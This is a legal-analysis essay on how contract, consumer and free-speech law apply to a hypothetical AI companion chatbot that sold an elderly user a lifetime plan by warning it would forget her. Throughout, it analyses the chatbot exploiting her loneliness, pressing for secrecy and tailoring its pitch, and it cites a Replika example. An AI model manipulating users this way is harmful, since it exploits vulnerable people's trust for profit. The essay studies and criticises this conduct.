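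Milder threats require a stronger causal link. According to a textbook summary from Oxford University Press, a threat to property must be a significant reason for the contract. For economic pressure, the UK Supreme Court's *Times Travel* judgment (2021) requires that the pressure be a "significant cause" of the contract and that the victim had no reasonable alternative to giving in. A Birmingham travel agency had given up its claims for unpaid commission after Pakistan International Airlines, which supplied almost all the tickets it sold, cut its allocation from 300 tickets to 60. Nobody disputed that the pressure caused the agency to sign, but the agency lost because the airline's threats were lawful and the court did not consider them illegitimate. Ruth should avoid calling the warning economic duress, because erasing old memories may be lawful and she could have stayed on the monthly plan.

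Under European consumer law, a regulator can rely on the likely effect of a practice and need not prove why any particular customer bought. Figueroa (2026), in *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, points to the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive's rule on misleading omissions, which covers a seller that conceals its commercial purpose if this is likely to change the average consumer's decision. The rule can apply even if every statement in the pitch is true. Ruth's chatbot spoke as a friend while following an instruction to raise sales, so a regulator could use this rule as well as the ban on aggressive practices.

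Claims for damages usually require the most proof of causation. Even in fraud, where the rules favour the victim, what would otherwise have happened affects how much she recovers. The judges in *Williams* relied on *Downs v Chappell*, in which a couple bought a bookshop after the seller lied about its profits. The trial judge dismissed their claim because they had not proved that the true figures would have put them off. The Court of Appeal held that they only had to prove that the lies induced them to buy, but it still had to decide what they had lost. In an ordinary injury claim, the claimant must prove that the defendant's wrong probably caused the harm. Tortini's *Relative Risk of Two in Medical Malpractice Cases* (2014), a post on an injury-law blog, quotes Judge Jack Weinstein, who put this as a probability of more than 50%.

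### What a rise from 30% to 36% can prove

Suppose the company tests two pitches on similar customers, and 30% buy after the standard pitch and 36% after the tailored one. Assume also that anyone who would buy after the standard pitch would buy after the tailored one.

- Of every 100 customers who receive the tailored pitch, 36 buy.
- Thirty of them would have bought after the standard pitch too.
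- The other 6 bought because of the tailoring, which is 6 in 36, or about 17%.

If a court knows nothing else about a buyer, the chance that tailoring made the difference is therefore about one in six. The share of buyers who bought because of the tailoring is (*R* − 1) ÷ *R*, where *R* is the tailored rate divided by the standard rate, here 1.2. The share exceeds one half only when *R* is above 2, which here would require more than 60% of customers to buy after the tailored pitch.

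American judges have dealt with this arithmetic in lawsuits over drugs and medical implants. Many use a doubling of risk as the threshold, according to Tortini's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation*. One court thought a 1.24-fold increase in a marker of disease among women with breast implants was too close to no increase to deserve serious consideration. The tailoring effect in the invented example is slightly smaller.

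In an experiment by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, an instruction to push sponsored books raised the share of people choosing one from 26.8% to 61.2%. If the push put nobody off a sponsored book they would otherwise have chosen, it caused about 56% of the sponsored choices made under it. That is enough to meet a more-likely-than-not standard, so an individual buyer could in principle prove causation with statistics alone. The books were free, however, so the experiment is weak evidence about the sale of a $3,000 plan.

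The 17% figure is correct only if the tailored pitch put nobody off. If it drove away 4 of the 30 people who would otherwise have bought, then 10 of the 36 buyers, or 28%, bought because of it. Comparing averages can't show how many people the pitch drove away, so 17% is a minimum.

Timing can also hide an effect. The American Law Institute's reporters have argued that the doubling rule is unreliable when an exposure only makes a disease appear sooner. Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) replies that researchers can measure the risk within particular periods. Similarly, if a pitch makes people buy in March instead of June, a sales count at the end of March will show an effect that a year-end count would miss.

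A court must also choose the right comparison. If the standard pitch already includes the warning about forgetting, the 6-point difference measures only the effect of the tailoring. To measure the warning's effect, the company or a regulator would have to use a comparison pitch that gives accurate reasons but leaves out the warning.

Ruth's own evidence could raise the probability that the warning caused her purchase well above the one in six for a random buyer. If she had turned down the plan twice after ordinary offers, then bought it minutes after the warning, she would clearly not be one of the 30 who say yes to anything. She might still have changed her mind for some other reason. A message asking the chatbot whether it would really forget her would also help.

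A regulator doesn't have to identify which customers were swayed. With 10,000 customers in each group, 3,600 buy the plan after the tailored pitch and 3,000 after the standard one. The margin of error is about 1.3 percentage points, so the tailored pitch probably produced between 470 and 730 extra sales. At $3,000 each, the central estimate of 600 extra sales is worth $1.8 million to the company.

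The best argument for public enforcement is that if every buyer had to sue separately with only these statistics, all 3,600 would lose and the company would keep the whole $1.8 million. When the company holds most of the evidence, a presumption also helps by making it explain a suspicious sale.

If all 3,600 buyers got their money back, five out of six refunds would go to people who would have bought anyway. If a regulator instead recovered only the $1.8 million and divided it equally, each buyer would get $500, which is too little for those the pitch swayed and a windfall for the rest. The reasoning in *Williams* supports full refunds for buyers whose trust the seller exploited, because all of them lost a free choice. It is much less persuasive for customers like the student who laughed at the same warning.

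### Which records to ask for

| Record | What it could show | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation logs | The pitch, what led up to it, and whether Ruth hesitated | The app company; Ruth has her own chat history |
| System instructions | What the company told the model to achieve, and any limits it set | The app company |
| Remembered user data | What the system had stored about her, and whether it retrieved her fear of being alone before the pitch | The app company |
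| Sales targets | How much pressure managers were under to sell lifetime plans | The app company |
| Reward signals used in training | Whether training favoured replies that came before a purchase | Whoever trained the model, perhaps a separate supplier |
| A/B tests, which randomly give similar customers different versions of a pitch | How many extra sales a tactic produced | The app company or a testing contractor |

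The A/B tests are the best evidence of causation, but also the easiest for a company to avoid creating. If the company never ran any, its logs may contain a rough substitute, because the pitches vary from customer to customer. An expert could compare customers who heard the warning with similar customers who didn't. But the model may have used the warning mainly on people who already seemed attached and might have bought more plans anyway.

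Ruth can consent to the disclosure of her own conversations but not those of other customers, which may reveal their illnesses, affairs and debts. A court can reduce this problem by ordering a sample with the names removed, although intimate conversations can still identify people. In November 2025, a magistrate judge in the news publishers' copyright litigation against OpenAI ordered the company to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed.

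The company will probably say that its instructions, reward signals and test results are trade secrets. This is a fair concern, since a rival could copy them and users could exploit them to trick the model. The usual compromise is to let only the lawyers and their experts see them, which protects the company's business without letting it hide the reason for the sale.

All this is expensive for a dispute over $3,000. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, warn that the money, time and stress of litigation keep people from holding chatbot companies to account, and that private chats are hard for outsiders to examine. They prefer Australia's online safety code, which requires regulated companies to file annual compliance reports and answer the regulator's questions. The code mainly covers harmful content such as pornography and self-harm material, so Australia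 would have to extend it to get much evidence about sales.

### What a court can order

Rescission undoes the contract, and restitution makes each side return what it received. *Williams* shows that a claimant can win rescission but that restitution may limit what she gains from it. Mrs Williams could have the charge set aside, but the bank's loan had helped to pay off earlier debts secured on the same property. The Court of Appeal sent the case back to decide whether the bank could take over the earlier lender's rights. Ruth would recover her $3,000, perhaps less the value of the service she had used. Deducting six months at the monthly price would leave $2,910.

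She might still hesitate to ask for rescission, because it would put her back on the monthly plan and, if the warning was true, she could lose the companion's memories of her.

Damages would probably bring Ruth less. The bookshop case supports a claim if the company lied to her, though the House of Lords later overruled it on how to calculate damages. She would have to show that someone at the company knew the warning was false or didn't care whether it was true. A judge would also have to guess how long Ruth, who is 78, will keep using the app. Compared with the monthly plan, she has lost $1,200 if she uses it for ten years and $2,100 if she uses it for five.

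Penalties and conduct orders don't depend on how much any one customer lost. Amazon's settlement over Prime included both. Chatbots require a different kind of conduct order, because a model forbidden to use one sentence can produce another with the same effect. The order should control what information the model is given to write the pitch, for example by keeping emotional memories out of sales prompts, and should require the company to test the results and keep the logs.

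The FTC may have trouble getting refunds for customers like Ruth. As Figueroa notes, the US Supreme Court curtailed the agency's power to obtain money in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). ROSCA gives it another way to get refunds but doesn't cover Ruth's single payment. The FTC could still stop the pitch, but it would have to use a slower administrative process to get her money back. Figueroa thinks the agency should use its power to write rules on unfair practices more often. A rule on companion chatbots would let it seek money from companies that broke it, though rulemaking can easily fail, as it did when the courts rejected the click-to-cancel rule.

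A court or regulator can also order a company to delete data and the models built with it. In its 2021 settlement with the FTC, the photo app Everalbum agreed to delete facial-recognition models and algorithms developed from users' photos. The FTC had accused it of misleading people about its use of facial recognition and about deleting their photos, so the case is a precedent on misused data, not manipulation. For Ruth's company, the equivalent would be deleting a reward model trained on pitches that exploited lonely customers. That would remove part of the company's gain that a refund would leave in place.

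An order to erase the companion's stored memories could hurt the customers, since it would bring about what Ruth feared. A better order would bar the company from using the memories for sales and let each user decide whether to keep them.

### Proposals to prevent the harm

One way to protect Ruth would be to give her something like the independent advice that can save a gift from a claim of undue influence, but it would have to be about her own purchase. In *Williams*, the solicitor gave his usual warning that the people signing could lose their homes, but didn't tell them that the firm's borrowing was going up or that those who weren't borrowers should get independent advice. The Court of Appeal called his advice "palpably deficient". A standard screen saying that lifetime plans are final would be no better. Ruth needed someone to tell her about the 200 months and ask why she was keeping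 the purchase from her daughter.

Suppose a short call with an adviser costs $100. Calls for all 3,600 buyers in the example would cost $360,000 and prevent at most 600 sales, or at least $600 per sale prevented. That may be worth paying to prevent a $3,000 loss, but clearly not to prevent the purchase of a $15 extra. A second AI model would be cheaper, but one supplied by the same company would hardly be independent.

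A cooling-off period is less burdensome. EU law already lets consumers withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, although they can lose this right for some digital content once they agree to immediate supply. If Ruth lived in Ireland and changed her mind in time, she might not need to prove influence. But she would spend those 14 days talking to the chatbot that sold her the plan. A useful rule would stop the chatbot from discussing the purchase during that time and require the company to send a reminder by post or email.

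Figueroa wants to separate companionship from selling. He argues that people expect care when they talk to AI companions, and that hidden advertising in those conversations exploits this expectation even if the product is good. One of his examples comes from the researcher Claire Boine, who had set Replika to friendship mode. After 16 messages, the app sent her one saying it missed her and offering a selfie. The picture was blurred, and she had to subscribe to see it clearly.

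Figueroa proposes that legislators ban all advertising in a companion's dialogue, including anything the company attributes to the companion's persona. Compliance would be simple to check from logs, and nobody would have to prove that an advertisement changed a purchase. He also points out that small losses to many customers add up, which courts hearing individual claims tend to miss.

The rule would have to cover a company's own upgrades as well as other firms' products, or it would not cover Ruth's case. Even then, the companion could say it was worried about forgetting her while a separate screen offered the upgrade. The rule might also stop a companion from answering a user who asks which hearing aid to buy, unless the law allowed unpaid recommendations when users asked for them. Companies that lost advertising income would probably charge more for subscriptions, which would hurt lonely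 people with little money. The case for separation is still stronger than the case for labels, since most people in the book experiment followed the chatbot's suggestions even after a warning.

The broadest proposal is a general duty of care. Fraser and colleagues would require companion companies to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and to act in users' best interests. This duty overlaps with the fiduciary duties that other scholars propose. They want it to be open-ended because rules aimed at particular risks don't address the power a company gains from controlling an intimate relationship. A company couldn't satisfy the duty just by following a list of precautions.

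Companies would object that they couldn't tell what the duty required or how much they might owe. Fraser and colleagues acknowledge that similar pressure led Britain to turn its planned duty of care for online platforms into fairly specific rules. They also acknowledge that following those rules protects a company from liability. They suggest that regulators and companies could write guidance together, and that courts could limit the duty through familiar ideas such as reasonableness. These measures would help with obvious cases, such as a plea to keep a purchase secret. It is less clear how a company could act in Ruth's best interests while selling her anything she could get more cheaply by staying on the monthly plan.

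Even if the company owed Ruth a duty of care, she would still have to prove that its carelessness probably caused her to buy in order to win damages, and she could fail for the same reason as the 3,600 buyers. The duty would help her more if a regulator could enforce it before anyone lost money.

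## Free speech and political persuasion

In the United States, Ruth's company has one more defence, which doesn't depend on the facts of her purchase. It could argue that its chatbot only talked, and that the First Amendment, which guarantees free speech, protects talk that persuades. On this view, a law against manipulation punishes speech for being effective, and a judge applying it would have to evaluate the content of speech to decide which appeals are too moving.

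### Is a chatbot's output speech, and whose?

The best-known ruling on this question came in May 2025, in Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character Technologies over her son's death. Judge Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, although the chatbot had no rights of its own because it is not a person. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, but had not explained why words strung together by a language model are expressive.

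Judge Conway relied on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett about social networks. If a company designs an algorithm to remove posts that take a certain position, the algorithm carries out the company's own choice. Barrett wondered whether the same is true if the company tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets the tool decide which posts are hateful. Ruth's company similarly told its model to raise sales and left the wording to the model.

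In a brief, FIRE, a free-speech organization, criticized the Garcia ruling for breaking with the tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media. Barthold's *AI and the First Amendment* (2026) argues that AI output is speech rather than conduct, and that treating it otherwise would let the government decide what chatbots may say. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* gives the example of a law requiring chatbots to recognize only two genders. This danger is a strong reason to protect chatbot output in general, and higher courts will probably do so. But some speech gets much less protection than other speech, so Ruth can still win even if chatbot output is protected.

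The company would also struggle to keep its defenses consistent. It would answer a claim of unconscionability by saying that nobody there chose the warning about forgetting, but to claim protection as a speaker, it would have to call the warning its own expression. It could instead rely on its users' right to listen, as Character Technologies did, but the listener in this case, Ruth, is the person suing.

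Later rulings have not settled the question. In July 2026 Google failed to end a lawsuit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Defamation is an exception to free-speech protection, so a win for Starbuck would not show that a state can punish true statements made by a chatbot.

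In August a federal court in San Jose ruled against several large technology companies. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which strongly disagrees with the ruling, describes it as protecting companies when they block content but not when they recommend it. Even if other courts followed that ruling, it might not cover Ruth's chatbot, which both recommended a plan and wrote an argument for buying it. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports a similar dispute over whether ChatGPT helped a gunman plan an attack at Florida State University.

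### Sales talk and personal data

Speech that proposes a sale gets less protection than other speech. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Central Hudson* (1980), a state can ban such speech if it is misleading or promotes something illegal. Otherwise, a restriction must directly advance a substantial state interest without limiting more speech than necessary.

If the warning about forgetting was false, the free-speech defence fails. If it was true, the state could cite its interest in protecting isolated customers from pressure, but would also need evidence that its rule helps. A ban on all tailoring would be hard to justify because tailoring added less than half a percentage point to persuasion in the largest political experiment. A ban on telling customers that they must pay to keep a relationship would be narrower and easier to defend.

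An AI companion's plea not to log off is harder to classify because it doesn't propose a sale. The European Commission treats staying on a service as a consumer decision, but an American court might treat the plea as ordinary conversation and protect it fully.

Rules on personal data face a separate obstacle, *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Drug companies were using pharmacy records of what each doctor prescribed to tailor their sales pitches. Vermont barred the companies from using the records for marketing without the doctor's consent, but let others, such as researchers, use them. The Supreme Court struck down the law 6–3, holding that it restricted speech based on content and speaker. The majority wrote that a state may not restrict speech because it finds the speech "too persuasive".

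A law that let a companion app use Ruth's memories for everything except selling to her would closely resemble Vermont's. The state could reply that Ruth confided in the chatbot herself, and that doctors can resist a salesman better than lonely customers can. Those differences are real, but a general privacy law would be safer. The majority suggested that Vermont would have had a stronger case had it allowed disclosure of the records only in a few well-justified circumstances. By analogy, a state could require consent for any use of intimate memories beyond the conversation itself, whether for sales, research or training.

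Disclosure rules are easier to defend, because courts are usually more lenient when a state requires a seller to give customers plain facts. A state could probably require the chatbot to tell Ruth that it is trying to sell her something and that the plan takes 200 months to pay for itself. But warnings made little difference in the book experiment, so disclosure may not protect customers much.

### What *Chiles* changed

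Colorado banned therapy that tries to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor there, uses only conversation, and some of her clients want this kind of therapy. Colorado argued that it was regulating treatment, not speech. In *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided on March 31, 2026, eight of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices disagreed. Justice Gorsuch wrote that "The First Amendment is no word game", so a state can't turn speech into conduct by calling it treatment.

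The majority also found that Colorado's law favoured one viewpoint by letting counsellors help clients accept being gay but not help those who wanted to change. Such laws almost never survive, because the state has to show that they are narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. The justices sent the case back to the lower courts to apply a stricter test.

*Chiles* makes it harder for a state to argue that a companion chatbot is a product or service and that its words are merely part of how it works. Judge Conway's distinction between the app's design and its characters' ideas would still support that argument for features such as memory or age checks, but less so if the alleged design fault is that the chatbot says affectionate things.

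Washington's list of forbidden techniques for minors could also face a challenge. It bars a chatbot from promoting isolation from family but lets it encourage a teenager to call home, so a company could argue that the state favours one view of family life. The comparison with Colorado is weak, since the law regulates how a company keeps children attached to its product and leaves the company free to criticize families in public. Still, the items on isolation and secrecy are more open to challenge than the item on paying to maintain a relationship, because that item concerns sales.

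Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, agreed with the result but thought a law that restricted speech by its content without taking sides would raise a "different and more difficult question". In her view, courts can relax their scrutiny when there is no realistic possibility that the government is suppressing ideas. That reasoning would help a state defend a ban on threatening to abandon customers, since the ban would apply whatever the customer or the company believed. Justice Jackson, the only dissenter, would have let Colorado regulate talk therapy as medical care.

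### The reply from contract law and *Molko*

Ruth's best reply is that courts have long undone transactions because of the words used to obtain them. Fraud consists of words, and so did most of the pressure on Donald Odorizzi. A court that returns Ruth's $3,000 does not prohibit any speech by the chatbot. The First Amendment can still limit contract law, however, because a court order is an act of government.

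That tradition has survived a conflict with religious freedom. In January 1979 two members of the Unification Church approached David Molko, a 27-year-old law graduate, at a San Francisco bus stop. They invited him to dinner and denied any religious connection. He went on to a rural camp, where lectures and group activities filled every day and a member accompanied him everywhere. He learned who they were on the twelfth day. By April he had given the church $6,000, and he later sued to get it back.

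In *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn* (1988), six of the seven California Supreme Court judges let Molko's claims of fraud and undue influence against the Unification Church go to trial. They reasoned that the law protects religious belief absolutely but can regulate conduct, and that hiding the church's identity to draw people into an environment of coercive persuasion was conduct. They did not decide whether anyone had brainwashed Molko, or whether brainwashing exists. The dissenting judge thought Molko had given the church money freely, because he had kept several thousand dollars and his closest adviser in the church had told him to do what he thought best.

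The court did, however, reject a claim by Tracy Leal, who sued with Molko. She said the church had in effect imprisoned her by making her believe that her family would be damned if she left, but the judges ruled that threats of divine punishment are protected religious speech. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Krishnas Did Not Brainwash Cypress Girl, Court Rules*, a California appeal court later rejected a brainwashing claim against the Hare Krishnas because they had not physically restrained the girl.

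A judge can easily find out whether an app deletes old memories. That makes the warning about forgetting from Ruth's company different from a threat that a family will go to hell, which a judge cannot test, though the company might compare the two. The company also controls whether the memories are lost.

### Penalties and bans

*Molko* is a weaker precedent for a fine or a ban than for a refund. The judges allowed private fraud claims partly because they thought a lawsuit by someone the church had harmed would burden religion less than the alternatives they considered, which were making brainwashing a crime, letting families forcibly "deprogram" members, and requiring recruiters to obtain informed consent.

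The U.S. Supreme Court drew a similar contrast in *Chiles*. A patient who sues for malpractice must prove that the professional's breach of duty caused an injury, and such strict requirements leave room for protected speech. Colorado, however, could fine counsellors or take away their licences without proving that anyone was harmed. Regulators often do not have to prove that a pitch changed any particular customer's decision, which is an advantage for them but may also be a constitutional weakness.

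The majority also refused to let states combine several old exceptions into a broad new one, so a legislature can't cite fraud, duress and undue influence to claim a general power to ban manipulative speech. The table shows how this affects the remedies Ruth or a regulator might want.

| Remedy | Best argument for it | Main weakness | Likely to survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undoing Ruth's purchase | An old rule that requires proof about her own case | Courts have not applied it to software | Yes |
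| A fine for a false warning | The First Amendment does not protect misleading sales talk | The regulator must prove that the warning was misleading | Yes |
| A fine for a true warning that exploits fear | It is sales talk, and the pressure is severe | There is less tradition behind it, and "exploits" is vague | Uncertain |
| A ban on using memories only for sales | It protects confidences | It resembles the law in *Sorrell* | Uncertain |
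| A ban on all manipulative conversation | It would protect people who never buy anything | It covers fully protected speech | Probably not |

### Why political persuasion mostly escapes

Suppose Ruth's chatbot uses her fear of being alone to persuade her to vote for a candidate. She has no contract to undo, and a court can't reverse a vote she cast by secret ballot. Consumer law doesn't help either, because she hasn't bought anything and the candidate isn't a trader. The EU's ban on manipulative AI covers more than consumers, but it requires significant harm, which would be hard to find in one person's vote.

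American law also protects political speech more strongly than sales talk. The Supreme Court has refused to treat all false statements as unprotected, so a lie about a candidate's tax plan may be legal even though a similar lie about a subscription would not be. This matters for chatbots because the methods that made them most persuasive about politics also tended to make them less accurate.

Existing doctrines can protect Ruth's savings from a political chatbot, but not her vote. If the chatbot persuaded her to give the campaign $3,000, she could claim undue influence, as she could for any other gift. The California Supreme Court said that a political group that deceived someone into undergoing coercive persuasion would be liable for fraud just as a church would.

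Britain has a separate offence of undue influence in elections, which the Elections Act 2022 redefined. It covers violence, damage to property or reputation, financial loss, undue spiritual pressure and other intimidation, as well as threats of some of these, when the aim is to affect how or whether someone votes. It also covers acts designed to deceive people about how an election is run, such as giving them the wrong polling day. The inclusion of spiritual pressure contrasts with California, where judges protected threats of damnation.

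A tailored argument about crime or pensions is not an offence under these rules, even if it is misleading or plays on a voter's fears. An AI companion that threatened to abandon Ruth unless she voted a certain way would come closer to an offence, because a prosecutor could call the threat intimidation. But the act must be *designed* to intimidate, and a campaign that had only told its model to win votes would deny that it had designed any intimidation.

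The EU's political advertising regulation, which has applied since October 2025, deals with tailoring more directly. Anyone who uses personal data to target online political advertising must have collected the data from the person concerned and obtained their explicit consent to that use. The regulation bans profiling based on especially sensitive data, such as political opinions or health, and requires advertisements to carry a label and name their sponsor. A party that ran a chatbot to argue with voters could not secretly use the voters' stored conversations.

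The regulation is written mainly for cases where an advertiser chooses who sees a message. The better view is that a chatbot reply written for one voter from her personal data is about as targeted as a message can be. But a party could argue that a chatbot open to everyone targets nobody, even if it words each reply differently, and a court would have to decide. The rules would not stop a party from frightening every voter with the same script. They are also hard to apply to a general assistant that leans towards one side because of its training, since nobody has paid for an advertisement and there may be no sponsor to name.

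Such rules can also hinder honest campaigns. Google and Meta stopped carrying political advertising in the EU in 2025 because they considered the regulation too difficult to follow. Their withdrawal made it harder for these campaigns to reach voters.

### Is it paternalistic to protect Ruth?

Even where the constitution allows a rule against manipulation, the rule may treat adults as unable to run their own lives. Ruth may value her companion more than $3,000. People make good decisions for emotional reasons, and a chatbot that knows them well can help. It might persuade Ruth to take her blood-pressure pills by mentioning a grandchild's wedding, or use her fear of being alone to get her to join a choir. Tailoring may also help charities raise a little more money. A broad ban on using personal feelings to persuade would prohibit all of these.

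This objection is much weaker against a claim that Ruth brings herself. The judges in *Molko* distinguished an earlier case in which parents had obtained court orders giving them legal control over their adult children to remove them from the same church. An appeal court overturned those orders because the children still wanted to belong, whereas Molko had left and was asking for his own money back. By the same reasoning, Ruth should be able to undo her purchase if she regrets it, but her daughter should not be able to cancel it over Ruth's objection unless Ruth has lost the capacity to decide.

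A regulator can't easily make that distinction, because a fine or ban also affects customers who are happy with what they bought. It would do better to target false statements, pressure for secrecy and threats to withdraw a relationship, which good advice seldom requires. Health services and charities could still tailor their messages, but would have to give up some effective appeals. If a charity told a lonely donor that its volunteer would stop calling unless she gave more, it would deserve no more sympathy than Ruth's company.

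The free-speech defence is strongest when the chatbot gives Ruth only accurate reasons to buy. The product is legal, the pitch is true and nobody has threatened her, so a state that fined the company because its pitch was too persuasive would probably lose in court. The state could still require the company to disclose the 200-month figure.

Ruth's claim of presumed undue influence could still succeed, because it doesn't depend on the pitch being improper. Solicitors can lose gifts from their clients without having lied, so the company could lose the sale despite its objection that its speech was truthful.
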